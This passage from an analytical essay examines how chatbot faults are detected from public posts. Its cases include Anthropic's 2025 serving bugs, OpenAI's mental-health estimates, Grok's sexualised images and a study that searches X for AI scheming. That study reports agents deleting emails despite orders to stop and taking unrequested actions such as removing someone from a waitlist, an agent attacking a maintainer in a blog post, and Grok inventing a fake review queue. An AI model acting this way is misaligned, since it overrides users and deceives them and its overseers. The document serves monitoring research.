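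Anthropic's server troubles in the late summer of 2025 show how hard it can be to reproduce a reported behaviour, even for the company that runs the model. Users began complaining about worse answers in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | When | Models | Effect |
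|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4, and until 28 August Opus 4 and 4.1 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Error in choosing the likeliest words | From late August; removed 4 September, for Opus 3 on 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most probable word sometimes vanished from the choices |

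The first fault sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

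When 0.8 percent of requests were going to the wrong servers, someone trying to reproduce a bad answer would have needed 373 independent requests for a 95 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and that server might still have given a good answer. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so requests were not independent. A user who had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back there for follow-up messages. One person could therefore keep getting poor answers while a colleague asking the same questions got good ones. A tester using Claude through Google's cloud service had almost no chance of seeing the fault, because misrouting there affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests.

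This helps explain why the complaints looked normal. Suppose that about a thousand users complain about bad answers in an ordinary week, give or take fifty. If a fault spoils a few thousand answers and one in a hundred affected users complains, the total rises by a few dozen, which is too few to stand out from the usual variation. The complaints were also inconsistent, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

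Anthropic's evaluations did not show the problem either, partly because, the company writes, Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If a wrong word appears in a calculation and the model corrects it two lines later, a test that marks only the final answer records a success. The scores were also noisy, so a small decline was hard to tell from chance. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users, which could have caught the misrouting.

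Anthropic's limits on reading chats that users had not submitted as feedback also made the behaviour harder to reproduce. If someone posted a screenshot on X but did not press the thumbs-down button, the engineers did not have easy access to the conversation.

The third fault was the hardest to track down. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable words, which returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and configurations. An older workaround had hidden the problem until August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. The fault's appearance depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so trying to observe it could make it disappear.

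Anthropic first saw this fault in Haiku 3.5, then noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, added Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but it removed the suspect code there as a precaution. It could do this because it already knew of a mechanism that might cause the fault and had a safer method to replace the code. With only an unexplained screenshot, it would not have known what to remove.

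All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot check its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its earlier notice was much less informative. In that notice, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact increasing from 29 August. Readers learned about the 16 percent peak only when the full account appeared on 17 September.

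### When the behaviour does come back

A successful reproduction is good evidence that the chatbot can produce the reply, but it does not show that people will see it in ordinary use. Claude reportedly gave its "darkest secret" again when others asked for it, but people who don't ask for a dark secret are unlikely to get one.

Testers can mislead themselves by searching too hard. Someone who tries fifty wordings may find one that triggers the behaviour but hardly any other user would type. Software can search far more wordings than a person can, and Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find behaviour "too rare to ever come up in practice".

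How often a fault occurs in real use depends on how often people type the triggering prompt and how often that prompt triggers the fault. In another example with invented numbers, an elaborate role-play gets dangerous advice in 40 percent of runs, but only one conversation in ten million contains such a role-play. A plain question about medicines gets dangerous advice in 0.1 percent of runs, and one conversation in a thousand contains that question. A tester who tries each prompt ten times will almost certainly reproduce the role-play fault but has a 1 percent chance of seeing the medicines fault. In 100 million conversations, the role-play will produce 4 dangerous replies and the medicines question will produce 100.

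## How many people are affected before a post raises the alarm?

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after it started releasing it, while Scatter Lab kept Lee Luda online for about three weeks. But Luda drew about 750,000 users in all, whereas about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by the end of March 2025, according to a list of OpenAI's announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If the flattery affected only 1% of them, it affected 5 million people, more than six times Luda's total number of users.

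A more useful measure of delay is exposure before repair, the number of conversations a fault affects before the developer fixes it. Some of these take place before the developer notices a post about the fault, and the rest while its staff are fixing it.

### Counting conversations instead of days

Let *V* be the number of conversations a day on the service and *p* the fraction of them that the fault affects. Let *q* be the chance that an affected conversation leads to a post that the developer notices, and *D* the number of days from that post to the repair.

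Each affected conversation is like a lottery ticket that wins with probability *q*. The chance that the first noticed post comes from the *n*th affected conversation is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>*q*, and the average value of *n* is 1/*q*. The fault affects *Vp* conversations a day, so the first noticed post takes 1/(*Vpq*) days on average. During the *D* days that follow, the fault affects another *VpD* conversations. Therefore

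expected exposure before repair ≈ 1/*q* + *VpD*

The table applies this to two faults in the same chatbot. All the inputs are invented: a billion conversations a day, one noticed post for every 10,000 affected conversations, and three days from post to repair.

| | Rare fault | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations affected (*p*) | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Conversations affected per day | 1,000 | 1 million |
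| Affected before the first noticed post | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average wait for that post | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| Affected between post and repair | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Total | 13,000 | about 3 million |

The two faults call for different remedies. Repairing the rare fault in one day instead of three would spare 2,000 conversations, but noticing twice as many posts would spare 5,000. For the common fault, noticing twice as many posts would still spare only 5,000 conversations out of 3 million, whereas repairing it two days sooner would spare 2 million. With these values of *q* and *D*, the two parts of the exposure are equal when a fault affects about 3,300 conversations a day.

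ChatGPT plausibly handles a billion conversations a day. OpenAI counted 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 2.6 billion a day, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If people still write at the same rate, they send about 4.4 billion messages a day, or roughly a billion conversations of four or five messages each.

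The value of *q* is much harder to guess. The r/ChatGPT posts that Dai and colleagues studied came from 89,346 users over three years, or about one for every 9,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. For some faults, *q* could be far lower than 1 in 9,000. For others it could be far higher, because people also post elsewhere and a shocking reply may lead someone to post for the first time.

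### What a larger service changes

1/*q* does not depend on *V*, so a larger service gets its first noticed post sooner but after the same number of affected conversations. Suppose a small company's chatbot has a million conversations a day and the same rare fault, which affects one conversation a day. The first noticed post then takes 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, and the company will probably have replaced the chatbot long before then. On the service with a billion conversations a day, the fault affects people a thousand times as fast, so the post arrives in ten days on average.

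A developer that sees a first post can estimate how many conversations the fault has already affected without knowing how common the fault is. If its staff believe that one affected conversation in 10,000 leads to a post they notice, they should expect about 10,000 affected conversations already, whether these took ten days or 14 minutes to accumulate. They do need the fault's rate to work out how many more conversations it will affect each day.

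As a service grows, a fault affects more people each day it goes unrepaired. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, quotes the company's consumer product lead as saying that ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days. If people's habits and the fault's rate stayed the same, the fault would affect 20 percent more conversations a day at the end of that period than at the start. Users also make 1.5 billion images a week with ChatGPT, so a fault in one image out of a million would spoil about 1,500 a week.

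### Where the formula is too simple

The 10,000 conversations before the first noticed post are an average, and the actual number can vary widely by chance. Half the time, the post will come within the first 7,000 affected conversations, but one time in twenty it will take more than 30,000 (by the rule of three).

The formula also leaves out the delay between a conversation and people noticing the post about it. A user has to write the post and other people have to find it, so 14 minutes is unrealistically fast. If those steps take six hours, the common fault affects another 250,000 conversations.

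One noticed post may not be enough to make a developer act. Anthropic, for example, did not open its investigation when the first complaints of August 2025 appeared. If a developer acts after *k* noticed posts, the first part of the exposure becomes *k*/*q*. Waiting for 20 posts would let the rare fault affect 200,000 conversations over about 200 days, while the common fault would produce 20 posts in less than five hours.

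The calculation assumes that *V*, *p* and *q* stay constant. This causes little error for *V*, since even ChatGPT's growth of 20 percent in 60 days is only about 0.3 percent a day. A fault's rate can change much faster, as it did when Anthropic's misrouting grew twentyfold in less than four weeks. The chance of a post also changes, because people lose interest in faults they have seen before.

Finally, the formula assumes that each affected conversation leads to a post independently of the others. But once a post goes viral, other users learn to recognise the same fault and post about it too. This matters more for the second and third posts than for the first. Affected conversations can also cluster among a few people, as happened when Anthropic's routing kept sending the same users back to the wrong servers. Ten thousand affected conversations could then involve only 2,000 people, and if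 none of them ever posts anything, the wait could be much longer than the average.

### Harms that hardly anyone posts about

Small values of *q* have a drastic effect. This table keeps the two invented faults and changes only the chance of a noticed post.

| Chance that an affected conversation leads to a noticed post | Affected before the first such post | Wait for the rare fault | Wait for the common fault |
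|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 day | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 2.7 years | 1 day |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 274 years | 100 days |

Harms that build slowly probably belong near the bottom of the table. Someone might talk to a chatbot every night for six months and gradually stop seeing friends. Each of the 180 conversations may be kind and sensible, so there is no single reply to screenshot. The formula starts to fail here because it counts faulty conversations, and none of these is faulty on its own. Counting people would make more sense. Even Dai and colleagues' proposed monitoring method, which looks for gradual trends in posts, would not have detected the rise in emotional engagement with ChatGPT until October 2024, five months after GPT-4o's release.

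People who enjoy a chatbot's harmful behaviour may post about it, but their posts will look like praise. Someone whose chatbot has persuaded them that they have solved physics will want to announce the discovery. In March 2025, people wrote to Sam Altman to say that ChatGPT understood them in a unique way, and they do not seem to have thought they were reporting a problem.

Other harms are too private to post. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and gets a careless answer is unlikely to show strangers the conversation, though relatives may find it later. An article by the Australian Psychological Society, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, mentions a family who allege that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life.

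For some of these harms, the developer's records give an idea of how many people could be at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress or dependence in a given week. The last column applies the percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
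|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so you can't add the rows together. If the shares had stayed the same while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, the first row would now be 840,000 people and each of the others 1.8 million. But OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods, definitions and users changed.

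To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs it was looking for, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. The company acknowledges that its system flags some conversations wrongly. Because the signs are so rare, a few mistakes can distort the result. Suppose that 500 users in a million, or 0.05 percent, really show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everybody else will flag about 700 people, or 0.07 percent. If the true figure were 0.14 percent, a system that missed half the real cases but never flagged anyone wrongly would also flag 0.07 percent. OpenAI does not publish the error rates readers would need to judge whether its figures are too high or too low.

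The figures also describe the users' condition, not the chatbot's behaviour. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have answered most of them well. To estimate *p*, an outsider would need to know how often it answered badly, but OpenAI gives only the change in that rate. It says that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by about 65 percent for severe mental health symptoms and about 80 percent for emotional reliance, and it estimates a 65 percent reduction for suicide and self-harm. A fall of 65 percent could be from 10 percent to 3.5, or from 1 percent to 0.35. Among the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, 42,000 a week would still get a bad reply at the higher rate and 4,200 at the lower. If one in a million of those who got a bad reply produced a noticed post, the first post would take about six months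 on average at the higher rate and more than four years at the lower.

OpenAI does give absolute scores on tests made up of difficult conversations. The updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. But the company chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The experts who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed on whether they were acceptable in only 71 to 77 percent of cases.

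OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. For harms that users seldom post about, the company is likely to find a fault much sooner through such tests and searches of its own traffic than through a viral screenshot.

### Grok's sexualised images

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok made a huge number of sexualised pictures of real people, and outsiders could estimate how many because it posted them publicly on X. An X user could reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini" (AFP, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026), and Grok would post the altered picture.

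Users provoked these outputs by asking for them, but the safeguards also failed. The harm fell mainly on the people in the photographs. If Grok had sent each picture privately, only the person who requested it would have seen it, and that person had no reason to complain. Because the replies were public, the people pictured could see what had been done to them and object. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January about an image of herself.

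The first warnings came much earlier. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technology behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok publicly removing women's clothes in images on X. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that a new editing feature came out on 29 December. Two days later, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest then rose sharply. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

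Those counts come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation that used data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Total images | 4.4 million in 9 days | 4.6 million in 11 days |
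| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| How it sorted them | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted analysis |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

CCDH extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It found that 12,995 of them were sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 in the full set. It also found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which scales up to 23,338.

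Sampling error has little effect on the estimate of 3 million. With a random sample of 20,000, the true share should be within about 0.7 percentage points of the measured 65 percent, or some 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Misclassified images could affect both estimates more. CCDH counted anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, which helps explain why its share is higher than the newspaper's. It also classified pictures by what they showed, so the 3 million may include pictures of people who had agreed to be in them.

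An outsider who sees only part of the stream can greatly underestimate the number of images. On 31 December the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it was watching, and called this conservative, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates CCDH's average over the 11 days as 190 a minute. The two figures cover different dates and use different definitions, but much of the gap is probably because Copyleaks was watching so little of the stream.

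X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, or on the 9th, according to Holyrood. On the 14th it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. In the formula, the wait for a noticed post was negligible, and nearly all the exposure came from the slow response. On the newspaper's lower estimate, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so each day's delay did a lot of harm. Publicity can also increase the exposure. The number of images rose about fourteenfold after Musk's post, and some of the people who heard of the scandal presumably went to X to try the feature themselves.

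Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had launched investigations before X announced the restriction of 14 January, according to The Decoder. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) records that the commissioner opened two complaints on 15 January, after news reports of the images. He ruled in June that the companies had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards, according to Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. The British media regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation in January and said in October that it would now determine whether X had complied with its duties.

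The restrictions did not remove the pictures Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online, where people could view and copy them. For harms of this kind, exposure continues after the fix until someone takes the material down.

Outsiders could count the images only while they could collect posts from X. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Musk had also sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X for a report on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when CCDH published its count of Grok's images.

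The January restrictions applied to Grok's account on X but not to its separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. By October, the company had stopped people in Britain from making pornographic content on either, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Neither estimate includes images made in the app or on the website, and only the company could count them.

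## Can public posts be monitored without waiting for one to go viral?

The people who counted Grok's sexualised images already knew what to look for. It is harder to find a fault that nobody has named yet, in posts that hardly anyone has read. Two research groups published systems for this in 2026. One searches X for individual cases of deceptive or disobedient AI, and the other monitors r/ChatGPT for slow changes in what people discuss.

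### Searching X for scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London ran the search of X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system works towards something its user or developer does not want and conceals it. If a chatbot is asked to read ten sources and reads two but claims to have read all ten, that might be scheming or an ordinary error. The researchers also collect "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only a misaligned goal or only concealment. For example, a chatbot might openly ignore an instruction.

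Most earlier evidence of scheming came from experiments, where a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Some tests also strongly encourage bad behaviour. Public posts show what happens in real use. The researchers narrowed millions of them down to a few hundred incidents in four stages.

| Stage | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A keyword search found posts with an image or share link, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts |
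| Screening | A cheap language model removed posts that seemed irrelevant | 183,420 reports |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 read the text and images and gave each report a score from 0 to 9 | 895 reports scoring at least 5 |
| Merging | Software and reviewers combined reports of the same event | 698 incidents |

The screening model had to rate a doubtful post higher, because a later stage could still reject it. By contrast, Claude had to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt, and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence suggested scheming.

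A report that makes a claim without evidence scores 2. It scores 3 if there is some evidence but an innocent explanation is at least as likely, and 4 if the behaviour is unusual but the context is unclear. A score of 5 requires a screenshot or transcript that makes scheming more plausible than an innocent explanation, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A report that scores 7 should worry a sceptical expert, and a score of 9 should be extremely rare.

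The total depends heavily on the pass mark. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a pass mark of 6 would have reduced the total to 182. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected code from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

Many serious chatbot faults would fail this test. Google's advice to put glue on pizza would score 1, because the rubric classes it as a mundane error. Grok's sexualised images would probably score no higher, since users asked for them. The 698 incidents therefore don't cover everything that went wrong with AI on X in those five months.

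Most of the paper's examples involve agents that write code or manage files and email, but a few involve chatbots. In one, Grok told a user over several months that their suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, were in a review queue that didn't exist. It supplied ticket numbers and promised answers within 48 to 72 hours.

Merging reports is hard because people describe the same event in different ways, and reports of separate events can use the same words. The software first grouped reports with similar summaries. It then joined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least loosely similar. This worked well for the 112 of 895 reports about a single event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. But the software also joined six reports of Claude deleting data that came from six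 different users over ten weeks, and these had to be separated in a final review.

That review covered only groups of three or more reports. The researchers describe it as manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 among the software for this step, so a model apparently helped.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts using the same rubric. The researchers measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which can be written as

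κ = 1 − *D*<sub>observed</sub> ÷ *D*<sub>chance</sub>

*D*<sub>observed</sub> is the average squared difference between the two scores for a post. *D*<sub>chance</sub> is the average expected if each expert's scores were shuffled among the posts. Squaring makes large disagreements count much more. Scores of 5 and 6 contribute 1, while scores of 1 and 7 contribute 36. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

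The experts reached 0.70. The researchers then ran nine language models on the posts, three times each, and chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it agreed best with the experts' consensus, at 0.77. Comparing these two figures slightly favours Claude, because the consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores. Averaging cancels out some of each expert's quirks, so the consensus is easier to agree with than either expert alone. The researchers also chose Claude using the same 52 posts on which they reported its performance, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

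Both figures measure agreement about how credible a post looks, not whether it is authentic. If someone forged a convincing screenshot of Claude deleting a company's files, both experts and the model might give it a 7, agreeing perfectly about an incident that never happened. The rubric removes jokes, advertisements and implausible stories, which probably catches careless fakes but not careful ones. The paper suggests contacting the people who post and prioritising share links, which would rule out forged images but not scripted replies.

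Some incidents also rest partly on what the AI said when the user confronted it. In one, an agent recommended a design that kept it at the centre of a system, then admitted to a "control bias". The researchers list this as an example of power-seeking. But a chatbot may confess to whatever a user accuses it of, as Google's AI did when it claimed to have invented a true news story. An agent deleting a file it was told not to delete is much better evidence, because the file is missing whatever the agent says about it.

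The 52 posts are also weak evidence of how often the system makes mistakes on the full stream. The researchers chose them by hand to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 205 of the screened reports scored 5 or more. When real cases are this rare, even a tiny error rate can account for a large share of the reports that pass. If Claude wrongly passed just one in 1,000 of the reports that should have failed, about 180 of the 895 that passed would be mistakes. A sample of 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low.

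The 3.2 million posts that the screening model rejected present a similar problem, because the paper doesn't estimate how many should have stayed. A reviewer could read a random sample, but it would have to be very large. If 10,000 rejected posts contained no real cases, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 3 in 10,000. Across all the rejected posts, that would still allow about 960 missed reports, more than the system found. To show that the system had missed fewer than 90, the reviewer would need to check about 107,000 rejected posts and find no real cases.

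Missed reports would distort a comparison between months less than a total count. If the screening model overlooked half the real cases every month, the total would be far too low, but the trend would be right. The trend would be wrong if the error rate changed, for example because people began to describe the same behaviour in words that the search did not include.

### Is scheming becoming more common?

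The number of incidents rose much faster than the amount of discussion.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Reports that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth of about 47 percent a month. When they allowed for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, the estimate fell to the equivalent of about 27 percent a month. More talk about AI therefore explains only part of the increase.

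These comparisons do not allow for how much people used AI agents. Several new agents and models came out during the study, including OpenClaw, the free agent framework behind the deleted emails, in November. The number of incidents depends on three quantities:

incidents = tasks given to AI × share in which it misbehaves × share that users post with good evidence

As a hypothetical example, suppose people give AI three times as many tasks and become 60 percent more likely to post a good screenshot when something goes wrong. Reported incidents will rise 4.8-fold even if the AI misbehaves on the same share of tasks as before. Famous cases may also prompt other users to post their own, and merging posts about the same incident cannot correct for this. The researchers accept that wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models could all have contributed to the rise. Their significance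 tests show that it was not a random fluctuation, but do not identify which of these caused it.

The search has since become a continuing project called the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far. Software developers posted most of them. In one, an Australian's OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place.

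The doubling looks less dramatic beside the earlier figures. If the observatory still counts the same way, July had roughly as many incidents as the 32 days to 12 March, which had 319, and June had about half as many. iXBT's *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026) reports that the centre called the latest two months the busiest so far. That is hard to reconcile with the March figure unless the counting has changed or the two months include August. A single monthly rise is weak evidence of a lasting change.

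The journalist Satyen K. Bordoloi criticises the study in an opinion piece for the website Sify. He divides the 698 incidents by the 183,420 screened reports, gets 0.39 percent (it is 0.38), and concludes that AI shows no scheming 99.61 percent of the time. This is a mistake, because the reports are not a sample of conversations. The figure reflects how strictly the reports were scored. The rate of scheming in conversations could be far lower or, for some kinds of task, higher.

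Bordoloi is right that a random sample of ordinary conversations would give a better estimate of the base rate. But sampling about 100 users, as he suggests, would miss rare behaviour. If those users had 20,000 conversations in total and none contained scheming, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,700. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that would be about 150,000 cases a day.

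He also objects that "scheming" implies intention, and argues that misunderstood instructions, lost context or badly set permissions could explain every incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly agree, writing that scheming is difficult to establish conclusively in any single case. The cause matters to an engineer trying to prevent a repeat, because clearer instructions might help an agent that misunderstood a request but would be less use against one that understood a restriction and found a way around it.

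### What news-based databases miss

According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the AI Incident Database contained "only a small fraction" of these incidents, though they give no figure. Such databases depend largely on news reports, and journalists have little reason to cover minor incidents, such as a programmer losing a folder. Entries can also take days, weeks or months to appear.

The OECD's incident monitor, for example, covers all of the study's nearly 700 cases in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), dated 27 March. Anyone who counted entries to see whether AI agents were deleting more files would find one event, even though the researchers had found hundreds.

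Part of the gap exists because the AI Incident Database catalogues harm, while the search of X also includes minor acts of disobedience that may be early signs of something worse. In one incident from the search, an agent signed up for an email service that its user had not asked for. That may interest a safety researcher without belonging in a catalogue of harm. A low overlap therefore doesn't show how many harmful incidents the database missed. Measuring that would require comparing only the cases that meet the database's definition.

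### Watching topics on r/ChatGPT

The search of X looks for examples of a kind of misbehaviour chosen in advance. PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), a system from Dai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, instead identifies the topics people discuss on r/ChatGPT and raises an alert when one grows. The researchers tested it by replaying 137,154 posts by 89,346 users, from December 2022 to November 2025, as if the posts were arriving day by day.

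The software first turns each post's title and text into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. A sparse autoencoder then learns a set of patterns, 64 in this test, without anyone choosing them in advance, and tries to rebuild each list from only a few of them. For example, it might combine a therapy pattern and a privacy pattern to rebuild the list for a post about whether ChatGPT can replace a therapist and whether the chats stay private. A language model reads posts in which a pattern is strong and names the pattern, and each named pattern is a topic.

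The topics go out of date as people find new things to discuss. PuLSE therefore tracks its error in reconstructing new posts, and learns a new set of topics when that error stays more than 5 percent above its original level. This happened three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The last update replaced a topic about Google's Bard with one about its successor, Gemini.

PuLSE uses a sequential test to decide whether a topic has grown, which can run every day for as long as necessary. An ordinary statistical test isn't suitable because, if it has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, running it every day will almost certainly produce one eventually.

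The sequential test works like a gambler who starts with one pound and bets that the topic has grown. Let *x* be the share of the day's posts that touch on the topic, and let *m* be a limit set 5 percent above the topic's past average. Each day,

new sum = old sum × (1 + λ(*x* − *m*))

The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier days. If the topic has not grown past the limit, the gambler will not make money on average, so the chance of turning one pound into ten is at most one in ten, however long the betting continues. PuLSE raises an alert when the sum reaches ten pounds, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 10 percent.

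If PuLSE monitors several topics, it divides this 10 percent among them, so each bet has to win more to trigger an alert. The sum must reach 30 pounds with three topics and 640 pounds with 64.

The therapy alert depended on which set of topics the system was using and how many topics it was watching. Some of the dates in the replay were:

| Topics learned | Topic watched | Alert if watched alone | Alert if one of 64 |
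|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Therapy | None | None |
| September 2023 | Medical and psychological advice | 19 December 2024 | 30 May 2025 |
| September 2023 | Gratitude towards ChatGPT | 25 October 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| April 2024 | Reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant | 20 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |

With three topics monitored, the alert for reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant came on 29 October 2024, the date Dai and colleagues emphasise. This was six months before the outcry over GPT-4o's flattery.

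### Would PuLSE have given a useful warning in 2024?

The alert dates come from a replay run by researchers who already knew what had happened. They picked the topics closest to therapy by hand because they had already found that posts about therapy were increasing. In April 2024, someone choosing three of the 64 topics might have picked privacy or cheating in schools instead. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that gratitude towards ChatGPT, which triggered an alert at about the same time, might not have seemed important to society then.

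Watching all 64 topics avoids having to choose among them. It delays the therapy alert by only about eight weeks, to 17 December, which would still have been a useful warning. But other alerts would have competed with it for attention. In the researchers' separate analysis of the full three years, the share of posts about ChatGPT's memory features almost quadrupled, and complaints about slow replies rose by about 70 percent. The 10 percent limit applies only to alarms about topics that have not grown, not to those about topics that have grown for unimportant reasons, so a person would still have to decide which increases mattered.

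The earliest topics, which the system had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, raised no alert. The therapy topic among them probably did not capture how people later wrote about therapy. A fault that people describe in new words may therefore go unnoticed until the system learns new topics.

The replay also used some information that a live monitor in 2024 would not have had. It left out posts that had fewer than two comments as of January 2026 and posts that had since been deleted. This probably had little effect on such a slow trend. The researchers have since put up a website that follows new posts every day, which allows a fairer test because nobody knows yet which topics will matter.

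It is also unclear how much anyone would have learned from the alert. OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance in the safety document it published for GPT-4o in August 2024, and Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post article about AI therapy from 25 October, four days before the alert. Press coverage at the time relied mostly on personal stories, so PuLSE would have added evidence that the subject was growing, but not that people were being harmed. Stories of ChatGPT's positive impact made up about 20 percent of the therapy posts, compared with 1.8 percent of all posts. Someone would have had to read the posts to see whether there was a problem.

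PuLSE also doesn't process images. If a post consists of an alarming screenshot and the words "um, what?", the system drops it because it falls below the ten-word minimum. If the caption is longer, the system analyses the caption but ignores the chatbot's reply in the screenshot. PuLSE therefore monitors what people write about chatbots, and could miss a wave of screenshots.

Its test is also slow by design. Suppose 2 percent of posts normally concern some topic, so the limit is 2.1 percent. The table shows the shortest possible wait for an alert when PuLSE watches only that topic and always bets the maximum.

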